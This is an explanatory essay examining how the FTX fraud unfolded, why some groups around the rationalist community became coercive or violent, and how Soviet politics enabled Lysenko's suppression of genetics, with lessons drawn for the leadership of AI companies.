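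Ray was suing the former leaders, so he had a reason to describe them harshly. The court appointed an independent examiner, Robert Cleary, who relied mostly on investigations by FTX's new lawyers and the government. In *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner* (2024), he agreed that a "limited and tight-knit group of executives" had committed most of the fraud.

### The people who left in 2018

The circle shrank in April 2018, when about half of Alameda's staff resigned, including Tara Mac Aulay, its co-founder and a former head of the Centre for Effective Altruism. She later said they had left partly over risk management and business ethics. Michael Lewis's *Going Infinite* (2023) describes how Alameda lost track of several million dollars' worth of the cryptocurrency XRP and Bankman-Fried kept trading anyway. The coins were later found, which probably made the people who had worried look foolish.

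Several of those who left warned leaders of effective altruism. Charlotte Alter reported in TIME in March 2023 that the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the movement, and two senior figures in its funding had heard complaints about Bankman-Fried. Her sources said the leaders treated the complaints as an ordinary quarrel at a start-up. In spring 2022 MacAskill offered to introduce Bankman-Fried to Elon Musk, who was then buying Twitter. When Musk asked whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, MacAskill replied, "Very much so!"

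The leaders had some excuse, because the complaints of 2018 concerned recklessness and dishonesty at a small trading firm. FTX did not exist until a year later, so nobody could have warned them then that it would take customers' money. But MacAskill had helped persuade Bankman-Fried to earn money for charity, and by 2022 Bankman-Fried was one of the movement's largest donors, so the people best placed to investigate him stood to lose a great deal if they found wrongdoing.

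The resignations also removed the people most likely to object to what happened later. Ellison had joined Alameda only weeks before they left, and she stayed.

### How customers' money reached Alameda

An exchange that lets customers trade with borrowed money protects other customers' deposits by automatically selling a borrower's holdings when the borrower's losses grow too large. Wang testified that he and Singh changed FTX's software in 2019, on Bankman-Fried's instructions, so that Alameda could have a negative balance. FTX also exempted Alameda from the automatic sales and eventually gave it a $65 billion line of credit.

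An ordinary FTX customer who deposited $100 and made no trades could withdraw at most $100, but Alameda could deposit $100 and withdraw $150, with the extra $50 taken from other customers' deposits. FTX also told many customers to send their money to bank accounts that Alameda controlled. Alameda spent customer funds on investments, property, loan repayments and donations to politicians and charities.

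In June 2022, after coin prices crashed, Alameda's lenders asked for their money back. Ellison testified that Bankman-Fried told her to repay them with FTX customers' money. This put customers' savings at risk and could lead to a much larger loss than the one Alameda would otherwise have had to admit. Ellison prepared seven versions of Alameda's accounts and sent a lender the one Bankman-Fried chose, which hid the debt to customers.

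Bankman-Fried, Ellison and Wang knew roughly how much Alameda owed. Singh testified that he understood the size of the debt only in September, when he confronted Bankman-Fried. He stayed at FTX and said nothing publicly.

Others knew some of the facts. Ryne Miller, the top lawyer at FTX's American company, learned over the summer that Alameda was exempt from automatic sales, and Can Sun, the top lawyer at FTX itself, learned it in August or September. According to investigators Cleary cites, neither knew that Alameda was spending customers' money. This resembles the hidden-profile experiments, in which nobody sees enough facts to reach the right answer alone. But the students in those experiments could pool their facts, while at FTX the people who knew everything had strong reasons to prevent that.

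On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that much of Alameda's wealth consisted of a coin FTX had created. A rival exchange, Binance, announced that it would sell its holdings of the coin, and customers rushed to withdraw their money. On 7 November Bankman-Fried wrote on Twitter that "FTX is fine. Assets are fine." That day Singh told Sun what had happened to the deposits. Sun testified that Bankman-Fried asked him for a legal justification, that he could find none the facts supported, and that he resigned. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, brought down by its customers' withdrawals rather than by anyone in the circle.

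### What happened to people who objected

FTX kept no record of complaints. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, working for the bankrupt companies, looked for them by reading every severance agreement. It found settlements totalling more than $25 million with seven people who had alleged wrongdoing, and concluded that FTX's lawyers hadn't properly investigated what they alleged. Daniel Friedberg, a senior FTX lawyer whom the companies are suing, handled most of the cases, including these:

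| Who complained | Main concern | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer at Alameda | Handling customers' money without a licence | Friedberg dismissed them; $2 million after less than three months' work |
| Compliance employee, FTX's American company | Weak checks against money laundering | Lost the job after three months; about three years' pay |
| Another employee there | Market manipulation and insider trading | $1.8 million after less than two months' work |
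| Executive there | Misleading regulators and investors | Friedberg suggested an apology to Bankman-Fried; resigned with more than $16 million |

The employee who received the $1.8 million settlement had a salary of $200,000. The companies' lawsuit also alleges that FTX then agreed to pay that employee's lawyer more than $200,000 a month for five years, and got one three-page memorandum in return. In 2019, FTX had similarly paid more than $3 million to an outside lawyer who sued it, both to settle the claims and to have him work for FTX.

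Some of the complaints may have been exaggerated, or made in the hope of a payment. One person who alleged that FTX mixed customers' funds with its own had been dismissed for inappropriate conduct, according to later reviews by two law firms. But the allegation was true, and FTX could have confirmed it by checking its bank accounts. A protected channel for complaints to directors outside the circle might have helped, but FTX had no functioning board to receive them.

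FTX dismissed some dissenters, but it also paid them very well to leave. Outsiders looking for signs of ideological capture would expect to see dissenters punished, and generous settlements are much harder for them to notice.

### The bet that Bankman-Fried said he would take

On his podcast in March 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried about a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying the one we have. Bankman-Fried said he would play if the new Earth was really an extra one, and would keep playing double or nothing. Ellison testified that he had told her something similar in private. She said he also told her that the only moral rule that mattered was to do whatever created the most good, and that rules against lying and stealing didn't fit with it.

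The doctrine behind this is to maximise expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities, with little or no aversion to risk. Someone who stakes $100 on these odds ends up with

0.51 × $200 + 0.49 × $0 = $102

on average. The bet is therefore favourable, and so is every repetition of it. After ten rounds of staking everything, the average is $100 × 1.02¹⁰, or about $122. But the player has to win all ten times to have anything left, and the chance of that is 0.51¹⁰, or about 0.12%. One player in 840 ends up with $102,400 and the rest have nothing.

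Most people would refuse to go on, because losing their last $100 would hurt more than winning another $100 would help. The Kelly criterion, a common rule for gamblers, is to stake the fraction of one's money that makes it grow fastest in the long run, which here is 2% per round. Bankman-Fried argued on Twitter in 2020 that the rule was too cautious for him. He meant to give his money away, and a charity can do about as much good with the second million as with the first.

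That argument is better than it looks. Suppose 10,000 donors with $1 million each play ten rounds independently. About 12 would end up with $1.02 billion each, or roughly $12.2 billion in total, which is more than the $10 billion the whole group started with. Charities would have more money, even though nearly every donor would have lost everything.

It fails, though, if one donor provides a large share of the money, because other donors' wins can't make up for his losses. It also fails if losing harms anyone else. The average gain on a $100 stake is only $2, so if each loss also did more than about $4 of damage to other people, the bet would be bad even for someone indifferent to risk (0.49 × $4.08 = $2). Anyone who applied the doctrine carefully would have had to count the roughly $8 billion that FTX's customers lost, along with the damage to the charities and the movement.

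Cowen's version has a harder problem, because one person would choose to stake everyone on Earth. If the builders of superintelligence are right that it could transform the world or destroy it, they are making a similar bet on behalf of people who haven't agreed to it.

### Belief, greed or missing controls?

Ellison's testimony is the best evidence that ideology played a part. She said that when she joined Alameda she wouldn't have believed she would one day send false accounts to lenders or take customers' money, and that she grew more comfortable with it over time. She had an incentive to blame Bankman-Fried because she hoped for a lighter sentence, but her account of his attitude to risk matches what he told Cowen in public, months before anyone was on trial.

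The people who resigned in 2018 are the best evidence against the idea that effective altruist doctrine caused the fraud. Many of them were effective altruists too and had heard the same arguments about doing the most good. If the doctrine had been enough to produce the fraud, they would have stayed. It wasn't necessary either, since Enron's executives hid the company's debts without any comparable philosophy.

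The second possibility is ordinary fraud with a moral cover. The appeals court wrote that Bankman-Fried had used FTX as "his own personal piggy bank", spending customers' money on property, political donations and investments. Days after the bankruptcy, a Vox journalist asked him in private messages whether his talk of ethics had been mostly a front. He said a lot of it had been, but later said people had misunderstood him. Neither answer is reliable, since the trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, found that he had repeatedly lied under oath. Crypto Valley Journal's *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal rejected unanimously* reports that Kaplan thought Bankman-Fried knew his actions were wrong and had made "a very bad bet about the probability of getting caught".

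The doctrine was probably more than a cover story for outsiders, since Bankman-Fried also preached it to his girlfriend. A person can believe that he is entitled to break rules for the greater good and also enjoy the penthouse.

Missing controls explain how the fraud was possible, whatever the motive. In testimony to Congress quoted in *New FTX Chief John Ray Blasts Crypto Firm's Previous Leadership* (Versprille, 2022), Ray blamed "absolute concentration of control" in a very small group of inexperienced people. An independent finance chief who compared customers' balances with the money in the bank would have quickly found the shortfall. Inexperience can't fully explain the fraud, though, because somebody had to write Alameda's exemptions into the software, and Ray's team found that Bankman-Fried had rejected advice to improve controls.

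These explanations are compatible because they account for different parts of the collapse. Bankman-Fried's decision to deceive customers looks like a familiar kind of fraud, the lack of controls let it continue for years, and shared ideals and friendship probably did most to keep Ellison, Wang and Singh from stopping him. It is impossible to tell from one case how much ideals and friendship each contributed, especially a case that is famous because it ended badly. Many people who accept the same philosophy have donated money for years without committing fraud.

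### After the collapse

The team running the FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's main charity for long-term causes, resigned the day before the bankruptcy filing. MacAskill, who had advised it, condemned any deception and said the movement had always opposed the idea that good ends justify it. Effective Ventures, the charity that housed several of the movement's main organisations, later agreed to return about $27 million. A law firm it hired found no evidence that anyone there had known of the fraud, but this did not rule out lesser failings. One trustee, Rebecca Kagan, resigned because she thought the movement needed a fuller investigation of its own mistakes.

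In June 2026 the appeals court upheld Bankman-Fried's conviction, sentence and $11 billion forfeiture order, according to American Bankruptcy Institute's *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried*. Kaplan had also refused him a new trial. Donald Trump has publicly declined to pardon him, and Bankman-Fried's projected release date is 2044, according to Protos' *Sam Bankman-Fried needs favor from Trump after failed appeal*. In September 2026 he asked the Supreme Court to take the case. He argues that the jury should have heard that FTX always had enough assets to repay its customers, who have since received their money with interest, according to The Block's *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Supreme Court to overturn fraud conviction* (2026). FTX based the repayments on November 2022 prices, so customers who had held bitcoin missed a large rise in its value.

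FTX invested $500 million in the AI company Anthropic for a stake of roughly 8%. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres count this investment among the links in their TESCREAL bundle. FTX's new managers sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, and White notes that the profit helped substantially to repay customers. If they had kept the stake and later share issues had diluted it to 2%, it would have been worth about $40 billion when Anthropic listed in November 2026, far more than the total losses.

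Bankman-Fried was therefore right about Anthropic. But the customers who wanted their money back in November 2022 couldn't have withdrawn shares in a private company, and none of them had agreed to buy any. Kaplan said at the sentencing that a thief who gambles with stolen money in Las Vegas and wins doesn't deserve a shorter sentence for using the winnings to pay it back.

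## Why have groups around AI-focused communities turned coercive or violent?

Unlike anyone at FTX, several people with roots in the neighbouring rationalist community stand accused of physical violence. That community, many of whose members live in the San Francisco Bay Area, formed around the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog posts on how to reason better. Many rationalists expect AGI to arrive soon and to cause human extinction unless people make a heroic effort to prevent it.

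In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), Ozy Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small groups in the rationalist community that adopted very strange beliefs. Some seem to have done no harm. Others became high-demand groups, which claim authority over much of their members' lives and make it hard to leave. Brennan, a rationalist, interviewed ten people with links to such groups, including former partners of Brennan's and the father of Brennan's child's best friend. These ties probably led to franker answers than most reporters would get, but they also gave Brennan reasons to think well of the community as a whole.

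### Six deaths

The press calls the followers of Jack LaSota "Zizians" after Ziz, the name she used to write online about veganism, gender identity and AI. *Vermont judge refuses to delay death penalty decision for Zizian* (Ramer, 2025) reports that her writing attracted young computer scientists who shared anarchist beliefs. LaSota's lawyers say that she rejects the name and denies that she and her friends formed a cult (ABC News, *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings*, 2026). Police and prosecutors link the group to six deaths.

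| Date and place | Who died | Allegation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, California | A member of the group | Members attacked their landlord, Curtis Lind, and one of them died | Lind survived and became the main witness against them |
| 31 December 2022, Pennsylvania | Rita and Richard Zajko | Their daughter Michelle took part in killing them | Murder charge in June 2026; she denies it |
| Early 2025, California | Curtis Lind | Maximilian Snyder murdered him | Unproven when Brennan wrote in August 2025 |
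| 20 January 2025, Vermont | David Maland, a Border Patrol agent | Teresa Youngblut opened fire during a traffic stop | Murder charge; she pleaded not guilty and could face the death penalty |
| 20 January 2025, Vermont | Felix Bauckholt, Youngblut's companion | Bauckholt tried to draw a gun | Both sides agree that officers shot Bauckholt |

The murder case against Michelle Zajko is circumstantial. WHYY's *Delco DA charges woman allegedly tied to extremist Zizian group with murder* quotes the district attorney as saying, "We don't have a smoking gun." Shell casings from Zajko's parents' house matched some from her backyard in Vermont. According to PhillyVoice's *Woman with ties to Zizians, a cultlike extremist group, charged with killing* (2026), investigators say they also found a list of mistakes that included leaving the casings behind. In court filings, Zajko has suggested that her father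 may have killed her mother and then himself.

Youngblut's lawyers dispute the official account of the Vermont shooting. According to court records, she fired "without warning". But according to a defence filing described in NEPM's *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting* (2026), agents already knew Bauckholt's visa was valid and decided, more than half an hour into the stop, to remove the pair from the car by force. If so, fear might explain the shooting as well as any doctrine does.

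Prosecutors haven't charged LaSota with any of the killings. She has pleaded not guilty to possessing guns as a fugitive, and in November 2026 she chose to represent herself, according to Ngo's *Zizian trans cult leader Jack LaSota to represent himself*, an article openly hostile to the group.

### Demons at a research organisation

Leverage Research, an independent organisation with many small research groups, became coercive, but nobody was killed. Its researchers developed "Connection Theory", which they said explained how a person's goals and beliefs fit together. They combined it with "belief reporting", in which people resolved to tell the truth and then said what they "really" believed. Someone briefly irritated with a partner might report not loving them and end the relationship.

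The researchers then began to think that mental processes could pass between people through tiny facial expressions. They called these processes demons, at first as a metaphor. Many came to believe that the occult could influence the subconscious. Eventually, even deciding who should buy groceries meant working around someone's fear of magic, and factions fought each other with occult rituals.

Former members of Leverage told Brennan that there was no single wrongdoer. One trainer broke people down in six-hour sessions and couldn't sleep because her own sessions gave her panic attacks. Some of the research groups stayed fairly normal, but they couldn't check the others because each group kept its work secret. Brennan's essay includes no reply from Leverage, and people who had a bad time there may have been more willing to talk.

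Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, had a dominant leader, Brent Dill, whom Brennan describes as an alleged rapist. When a follower objected to something he had done, Dill would consult several others and send the one who agreed with him to talk to the objector, who then heard only from the friend who took Dill's side.

### Did the beliefs matter?

Brennan notes that many academics who study such groups treat the beliefs as secondary and attribute members' obedience to isolation, lost sleep, threats or a manipulative leader. Studies of recruitment also emphasize personal ties. The sociologists John Lofland and Rodney Stark followed a small Bay Area group that expected the end of the world and reported in 1965 that converts typically had friends inside it and few close ties outside. Marc Sageman found a similar pattern among members of al-Qaeda.

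Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that their groups' beliefs were the main cause. Brennan thinks the Zizians acted on an obscure version of decision theory, the study of how to choose well, under which they should always escalate when threatened. They had argued for it for years before anyone was hurt. Snyder's case is the best evidence that beliefs were the main cause, because he seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog, so she had no chance to control his sleep or his friendships.

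But rationalists think that people should act on their ideas, so they may be too ready to attribute their friends' behaviour to ideas. Brennan also found no former Zizians to interview, and concedes that any account of the group's inner life is speculative.

Isolation explains Leverage better. Its researchers lived together, dated one another and relied on the organisation to provide meals, transport and therapy and to handle their post. Some were helpless after they left. Many members of the groups Brennan studied were also poor, ill or estranged from their families, so they had nowhere else to go.

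High stakes and vulnerable members weren't enough to ruin a group, though. Mike Blume was depressed and unemployed when he moved into Benton House, an early rationalist group house, and he believed that the future of the universe depended on his learning to program. He learned, and now works as a programmer and gives money to charity. The residents had jobs to find and things to make. Members of the dysfunctional groups, by contrast, described tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip was a sign of betrayal. Even at Leverage, the people building a cryptocurrency fared better than those who spent their days analysing each other.

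A group with a practical task finds out when it is wrong. An isolated group's beliefs may largely determine what it does, and its isolation keeps outsiders from talking members out of acting on them.

### Ten steps at 90%

Rationalists admire "taking ideas seriously", which means working out what a belief implies and acting on it. The invented chain of reasoning below shows how someone could reach a rule like the one Brennan attributes to the Zizians. It is not a record of what any of the accused believed.

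1. People make threats because threats often work.
2. Somebody who never gives in is therefore a poor target.
3. Other people can usually guess who will give in.
4. It is therefore better to have a general policy on threats than to judge each one separately.
5. If the policy has exceptions, people will disguise their threats as exceptions.
6. The policy should therefore have none, even when giving in would be cheaper.
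7. Resistance deters people only if it costs them more than they hoped to gain, so one should always hit back harder.
8. A landlord who threatens eviction over unpaid rent is making a threat of this kind.
9. One's work could affect all future life, so one's own safety hardly matters.
10. Neither the law nor the landlord's life outweighs all this.

The argument's ten steps lead to the conclusion that a tenant should be ready to kill over the rent. Someone who is 90% sure of each step, assuming the earlier ones are true, should be only about 35% sure that all ten are true (0.9¹⁰). Because each step seems likely on its own, it is easy to end up 90% sure of the whole argument.

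35% is far too high for this chain. Step 6 leaves out the harm from all the fights that a more flexible person would avoid, and step 8 assumes that a debt the tenant agreed to pay is extortion. If those two steps have probabilities of 50% and 30%, the chain's overall probability falls to about 6%.

Length alone doesn't make an argument bad. A mathematical proof with 100 steps, each 99.99% certain, is still about 99% certain. A conclusion can also be true for reasons outside the argument.

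Low confidence might not stop someone who multiplies probabilities by stakes, as Sam Bankman-Fried did, because even a 6% chance of protecting all future life can still seem worth pursuing. Brennan therefore suggests "ethical injunctions", or things a person shouldn't do even with a very good argument for them, such as murder. The case for such rules is that people who find a brilliant argument for killing are nearly always mistaken. If only one in 1,000 of them were right, a person who had just found such an argument should start with odds of 999 to 1 against it, however convincing it felt.

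### How unusual is the violence?

Police and prosecutors attribute four killings between 2022 and 2025, of the Zajkos, Lind and Maland, to people linked with the Zizians. That is an average of one killing a year. The American murder rate is roughly five per 100,000 people a year, so one killing a year would be average for a community of 20,000, four times the average for 5,000 and a fifth of the average for 100,000. Nobody keeps a membership list of rationalists, so their rate could be above or below the national average.

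The rate also depends on the years chosen, and 2022 to 2025 stands out only because the killings happened then. Counting from 2009, when LessWrong opened, would cut the rate by about three-quarters. A fairer comparison, with people of similar age and education, would make the rationalists look worse, because that group probably commits fewer murders than the average American. All four killings are also linked to one small circle, so they are very weak evidence about the thousands of rationalists who never met LaSota.

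To learn why groups go wrong, it would be better to compare small groups with other small groups. This would mean counting the communes, activist circles and group houses that formed in the Bay Area over the same years and finding what share became coercive or violent. One of Brennan's interviewees suspects that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, only "more interestingly dysfunctional". Until somebody makes that count, he could be right about coercion. But murder is so rare in any kind of group house that even one violent circle is a reason for concern.

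### The firebomb at Sam Altman's house

Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in 2026, and someone shot at the home of a politician who had backed a data centre. In a June 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, the journalist Jasmine Sun attributed both attacks to public anger at companies that admit their technology is risky and build it anyway. She didn't connect either attack with the Zizians or the rationalists, though an interview about public opinion can't settle whether a link exists. An attacker's fear of AI would be poor evidence of one, since most voters in the November exit poll were also worried about AI.

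Sun's explanation also differs from Brennan's. Sun thinks people turn to violence because they have no say, whereas the members of Brennan's groups felt like some of the most important people who had ever lived. When factories automated in the twentieth century, unions could bargain over wages and safety. Most office workers today have no union and know nobody at an AI company, so she thinks they will express their anger in other ways.

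Attacks could still make leadership groups more insular, because executives who need guards will probably meet fewer strangers.

### What carries over to company leaders

Company leaders have other options, so a director with savings and job offers elsewhere can argue with the chair in a way that someone who depends on the group for housing can't. Leaders also run organisations that have to produce something, and Brennan found that this requirement kept rationalist groups healthy.

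That protection covers only part of what they believe. The directors of Corvane, the invented AI company, soon learn whether a model works and whether customers will pay for it, but they don't learn from this whether it was wise to race. Their case for racing also depends on a chain of claims: somebody will build superintelligence, it will happen soon, only Corvane is careful enough, arriving first will let Corvane prevent a disaster, and hurrying won't make it careless. At 80% a step, the chance that all five hold is about 33%. Losing the race is also the kind of overwhelming danger that makes other considerations look small.

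Lists of cult traits are a poor way to judge a company. The host of the podcast Clearer Thinking guesses that people associate five to ten traits with cults and start to call a group "cult-y" when it has three or four. Many successful start-ups have two of the traits he mentions, unusual shared beliefs and a charismatic leader. *The cult deficit*, which discusses Peter Thiel's ideas, claims that every transformative business has some cultish elements.

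Brennan advises members of a group to keep friends outside it, test their beliefs against something external, and check arguments with someone they didn't meet through the group. A board could apply the last suggestion by choosing some of its advisers without the chief executive's help.

Secrecy is probably the closest parallel between AI companies and Leverage. AI companies have good reasons to restrict information, since rivals and foreign governments would like to steal it. But if only a few teams know what a model did in testing, colleagues elsewhere can't notice if those teams start explaining away bad results.

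## What happened when Soviet ideology overrode its biologists?

Some of the rationalist groups stayed sane because they could see from their practical work when they were wrong. Soviet farming was also practical work, with results every autumn, yet from the mid-1930s until 1964 Soviet leaders backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist whose theory of heredity was false. In 1948 they suppressed the correct theory.

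### Chilled seeds and changed heredity

Farmers sow winter wheat in autumn, and it won't flower until it has gone through a cold spell. A very hard winter can kill it. Moistening and chilling the seed replaces that cold spell, so a farmer can sow it in spring and harvest it that summer. Lysenko called this treatment *yarovizatsiya*, or vernalization.

Vernalization is a real effect, but Lysenko didn't discover it. Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky (2019), in *Lysenkoism Against Genetics*, trace it to earlier researchers in the United States, Russia and Germany, who had not seen it raise yields. Lysenko, the son of Ukrainian peasants, studied it at a breeding station in Azerbaijan in the late 1920s. He claimed that it would greatly increase harvests and that treated plants would pass the effect on to their offspring.

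Geneticists already knew the second claim was false. Gregor Mendel's pea experiments had shown that parents pass on traits in separate units, and T. H. Morgan's laboratory had located those units, the genes, on chromosomes. Genes sometimes mutate, but cold doesn't cause the particular mutations that would help a plant tolerate it. Chilling a seed therefore changes when that plant flowers, but its offspring need chilling again. To get a better variety, a breeder has to cross plants and select the best offspring over several generations.

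Lysenko also claimed to have turned winter wheat into spring wheat, and a careless experiment can seem to show this. Suppose a sack of 1,000 winter wheat grains contains five stray grains of spring wheat, and someone sows it in spring without chilling it. The winter plants produce no seed, while the five spring plants produce 30 grains each. The next crop is entirely spring wheat, although no plant has changed its heredity. Lysenko could have tested for this by starting with pure seed and counting the results, but he rejected statistics. Eric Ashby, a botanist who watched Lysenko's experiments while working in Moscow in 1944 and 1945, concluded that they had "so far proved nothing" (Krementsov 1996, *A "Second Front" in Soviet Genetics*).

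### Why the Party preferred him

The Soviet government wasn't hostile to genetics at first. Its leading plant geneticist, Nikolai Vavilov, collected seeds in about 50 countries because he thought crop diversity could end hunger. By 1925 he was running 400 research stations with around 20,000 workers, according to *Human genetics in troubled times and places*.

Stalin forced the peasants into collective farms, and officials seized their grain. Soyfer (2001) notes that Lysenko promised bigger harvests after the country had suffered long periods of drought and famine. In 1929 four specialists called vernalization promising but advised thorough tests before farms adopted it. The government ignored this advice and ordered farms to use vernalization in 1931. Lysenko also offered new crop varieties in two or three years, compared with the geneticists' four or five.

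Lysenko's background also helped him, because the Party wanted to replace the old educated class with people from worker and peasant families. He named his doctrine after Ivan Michurin, a Russian fruit breeder who had recently died and whose main ideas had nothing in common with Lysenko's. His supporters named genetics after three foreigners, Mendel, Morgan and August Weismann. Stalin already believed that living things could inherit acquired traits, and a theory in which the environment remakes organisms suited his plans to transform nature and people.

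By 1935 vernalization had proved very laborious and sometimes harmful, because treated seeds germinated less well. Lysenko blamed enemies for the problems. That year Stalin applauded him with the words "Bravo, comrade Lysenko", according to *The Soviet Creative Darwinism*.

### Vavilov's arrest

After the famine of 1932–33, the agriculture minister asked Vavilov to support Lysenko's work, and Vavilov did so in good faith, which helped Lysenko's career. Vavilov lost the presidency of the Lenin All-Union Academy of Agricultural Sciences in 1935, and Lysenko became president in 1938. In those years the state shot 12 of the academy's 52 full members on false charges. Lysenko can't be responsible for all of these deaths, because Stalin's purge killed people in every profession, but during the purge he publicly accused geneticists, including Vavilov, of obstructing him.

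In June 1939 Lysenko and his chief ideologist, Isai Prezent, complained to the prime minister that Vavilov was trying to give the impression that the Soviet Union persecuted science. Borinskaya and colleagues say this led to Vavilov's arrest in 1940. He died of starvation in prison in early 1943. At his plant institute, at least ten leading researchers were shot or died in prison, twelve spent years in prison or exile, and more than 26 lost their jobs.

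### The session of August 1948

Geneticists kept some university posts and laboratories, and after the war they nearly turned the Party against Lysenko. Biologists sent the Central Committee many complaints about him, and Western colleagues published attacks on his work. In April 1948 Yuri Zhdanov, the head of the Party's science section, joined the critics. According to *President of Stalin's Academy* (Kojevnikov, 1996), Party custom didn't allow an official to complain about criticism from below. Lysenko therefore wrote to Stalin to complain about Zhdanov, who ranked above him.

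Stalin had reasons to listen to Lysenko. A postwar famine had killed about 2 million people, and Lysenko was promising 15,000 kilograms of grain per hectare from a "branching" wheat, roughly 20 times the usual yield. Lysenko knew that earlier attempts to grow it on farms had failed.

Stalin edited Lysenko's opening speech before the academy met from 31 July to 7 August. The draft contained a lot of rhetoric about class, which had been central to Soviet ideology around 1930 but had since become marginal. Kojevnikov writes that Stalin corrected the draft's political line. On the evening of 27 July, Lysenko and the senior Party official Georgy Malenkov went to the Kremlin for final approval, according to Medvedev (2003), in *Stalin och Lysenko*.

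Lysenko had kept the preparations secret, and most of his critics weren't there. Of 56 speakers, eight defended genetics. One of them pointed out that farmers had sown millions of hectares with wheat and rye that geneticists had bred. In his closing statement, Lysenko announced that the Central Committee had approved his report. Three of the eight recanted immediately and four later. The geneticist Iosif Rapoport refused, and the Party expelled him.

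Some of Lysenko's supporters knew he was wrong. Pavel Luk'ianenko had used genetic methods to breed a high-yield wheat that resisted rust, a fungal disease, but he told the session that his work was based on Michurin's biology. This let him go on breeding good wheat, though it also presented a success of genetics to the Party's leaders as a success for Lysenko.

On 23 August the minister of higher education ordered universities to dismiss everyone who had actively opposed Michurin's followers. The best-documented figure is that 127 teachers, including 66 professors, lost their jobs that autumn. Vladimir Strunnikov, who later led an official commission on the history of Soviet genetics, put the total at several thousand, but his count included people who were demoted or lost leadership positions. Three biologists killed themselves. Officials destroyed textbooks and collections of mutant strains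 that researchers would have needed to start again.

The Academy of Sciences, a separate body, lost fewer people. Its president, the physicist Sergei Vavilov, was Nikolai's brother. He publicly praised Lysenko's biology and in return was allowed to handle the purge internally. He wrote in his diary that everything was "so sad and shameful".

### Did Lysenko cause the famines?

The dates of the Soviet famines don't support the popular claim, repeated in *Stalin decided what was good science. Millions starved* (2026), that millions of people died because of Lysenko. About 6 million people died in the famine of 1932–33, after collectivization, grain seizures and crop failures. Lysenko was still a rising agronomist then, and he contributed less to the famine than it did to his career. The postwar famine followed four years of war, much of it fought on Soviet farmland.

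Lysenko's methods probably reduced the country's food supply, since they wasted seed and labour and held back plant breeding. To estimate any resulting deaths, a historian would have to know how much grain the treated fields lost and whether hungry people would have received it. In the early 1930s the state was taking grain from people who were starving, so a larger harvest might not have fed them.

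### The slow end

Stalin's support for Lysenko weakened before he died. *From Partiinost' to Nauchnost' and Not Quite Back Again* (Pollock, 2009) describes harsh criticism of Lysenko within the Central Committee in Stalin's last years. Prezent lost all his posts in 1951, and a botanical journal attacked Lysenko's views on species in 1952. After Stalin died in March 1953, Lysenko won over Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, with new promises of larger harvests.

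In 1955 more than 300 scientists signed a letter asking the Party to end Lysenko's dominance. The signatories included leaders of the nuclear and space programmes, whom the government could hardly do without. Lysenko lost the academy's presidency but remained Khrushchev's adviser. Over the next two years, physics institutes opened laboratories for geneticists. Khrushchev was still praising Lysenko at a Central Committee meeting in June 1959, according to *Sobolev of the Euler School* (2008).

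After the Party removed Khrushchev in October 1964, genetics returned to schools and universities, but Lysenko's followers kept many of their posts. Pavel Lobanov, who had chaired the 1948 session, became president of the agricultural academy in 1965 and stayed until 1978.

### Doctrine, patronage or hunger?

Krementsov writes that historians have usually explained Lysenko's success by Stalin's personality, Marxist ideology and the problems of Soviet farming, but they disagree about which mattered most. David Joravsky, in *The Lysenko Affair* (1970), emphasises farming and the officials who wanted quick results from it. Valery Soyfer gives more weight to Lysenko himself and his powerful protectors. Nils Roll-Hansen, in *The Lysenko Effect* (2005), argues that Lysenko began with respectable research and benefited from a science policy, also supported by many scientists, that demanded practical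 results.

Krementsov argues that foreign policy also played a part. During the war, the government encouraged contact with Western scientists, and geneticists used these contacts to get help against Lysenko. Once the Cold War began, the same contacts made them look disloyal.

Doctrine alone is a poor explanation of Stalin's support for Lysenko, because Stalin rewrote the doctrine in Lysenko's speech to suit the politics of the day. He also rejected a similar theory in linguistics. Nikolai Marr's followers presented their anti-Western theory of language as Marxist, much as Lysenko did with his theory of heredity, but in 1950 Stalin sided with traditional scholarship. He wrote that science can't develop without "the freedom of criticism", but didn't extend that freedom to geneticists.

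Hunger explains why leaders wanted to believe Lysenko in 1931 and again in 1948, but it should also have made them drop him when his methods failed. Patronage fits the timing best. Lysenko rose when Stalin favoured him, nearly fell when Stalin lost patience, recovered under Khrushchev and fell when Khrushchev did. The discovery of DNA's structure in 1953 made his ideas look absurd even to people outside biology, but he kept his influence for another 11 years, mainly because Khrushchev supported him.

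### The physics conference that never met

After the 1948 session, other disciplines held their own meetings against "idealism", the Marxist term for philosophies that put mind before matter. Critics had long accused quantum mechanics and relativity of idealism. Physicists planned a conference for 21–26 March 1949, with 600 participants, but it never took place.

The usual explanation is that the Soviet Union needed an atomic bomb and couldn't build one without those theories. Vizgin's *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism* (1999) argues that physicists used the bomb to save their subject from the fate of biology. In the best-known version, Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the bomb project, warned the security chief Lavrenty Beria that the conference would hurt the work. According to the American Spectator's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1995),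 a review of David Holloway's history of the project, Stalin cancelled the conference and told Beria, "Leave them in peace."

Kojevnikov found no document in the committee's archives to support the Kurchatov story. He doubts it partly because Kurchatov hadn't yet built a bomb and so had limited influence, and because no official could admit that correct philosophy might harm correct physics. According to a review in International Socialism of Pollock's book on Stalin and science, the records Pollock studied contain no explicit reason either, though the reviewer still thinks the bomb is the obvious one.

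Kojevnikov also thinks the conference threatened physics less than people assume. Physicists at Moscow University resented the Academy of Sciences for its control of journals, privileges and money, and they used the committee's sessions to attack its leading members, many of them Jewish. The draft resolution blamed individuals for admiring the West and called for more university funding, but it didn't ban quantum mechanics. On this evidence, the conference would probably have damaged careers and left the theories alone.

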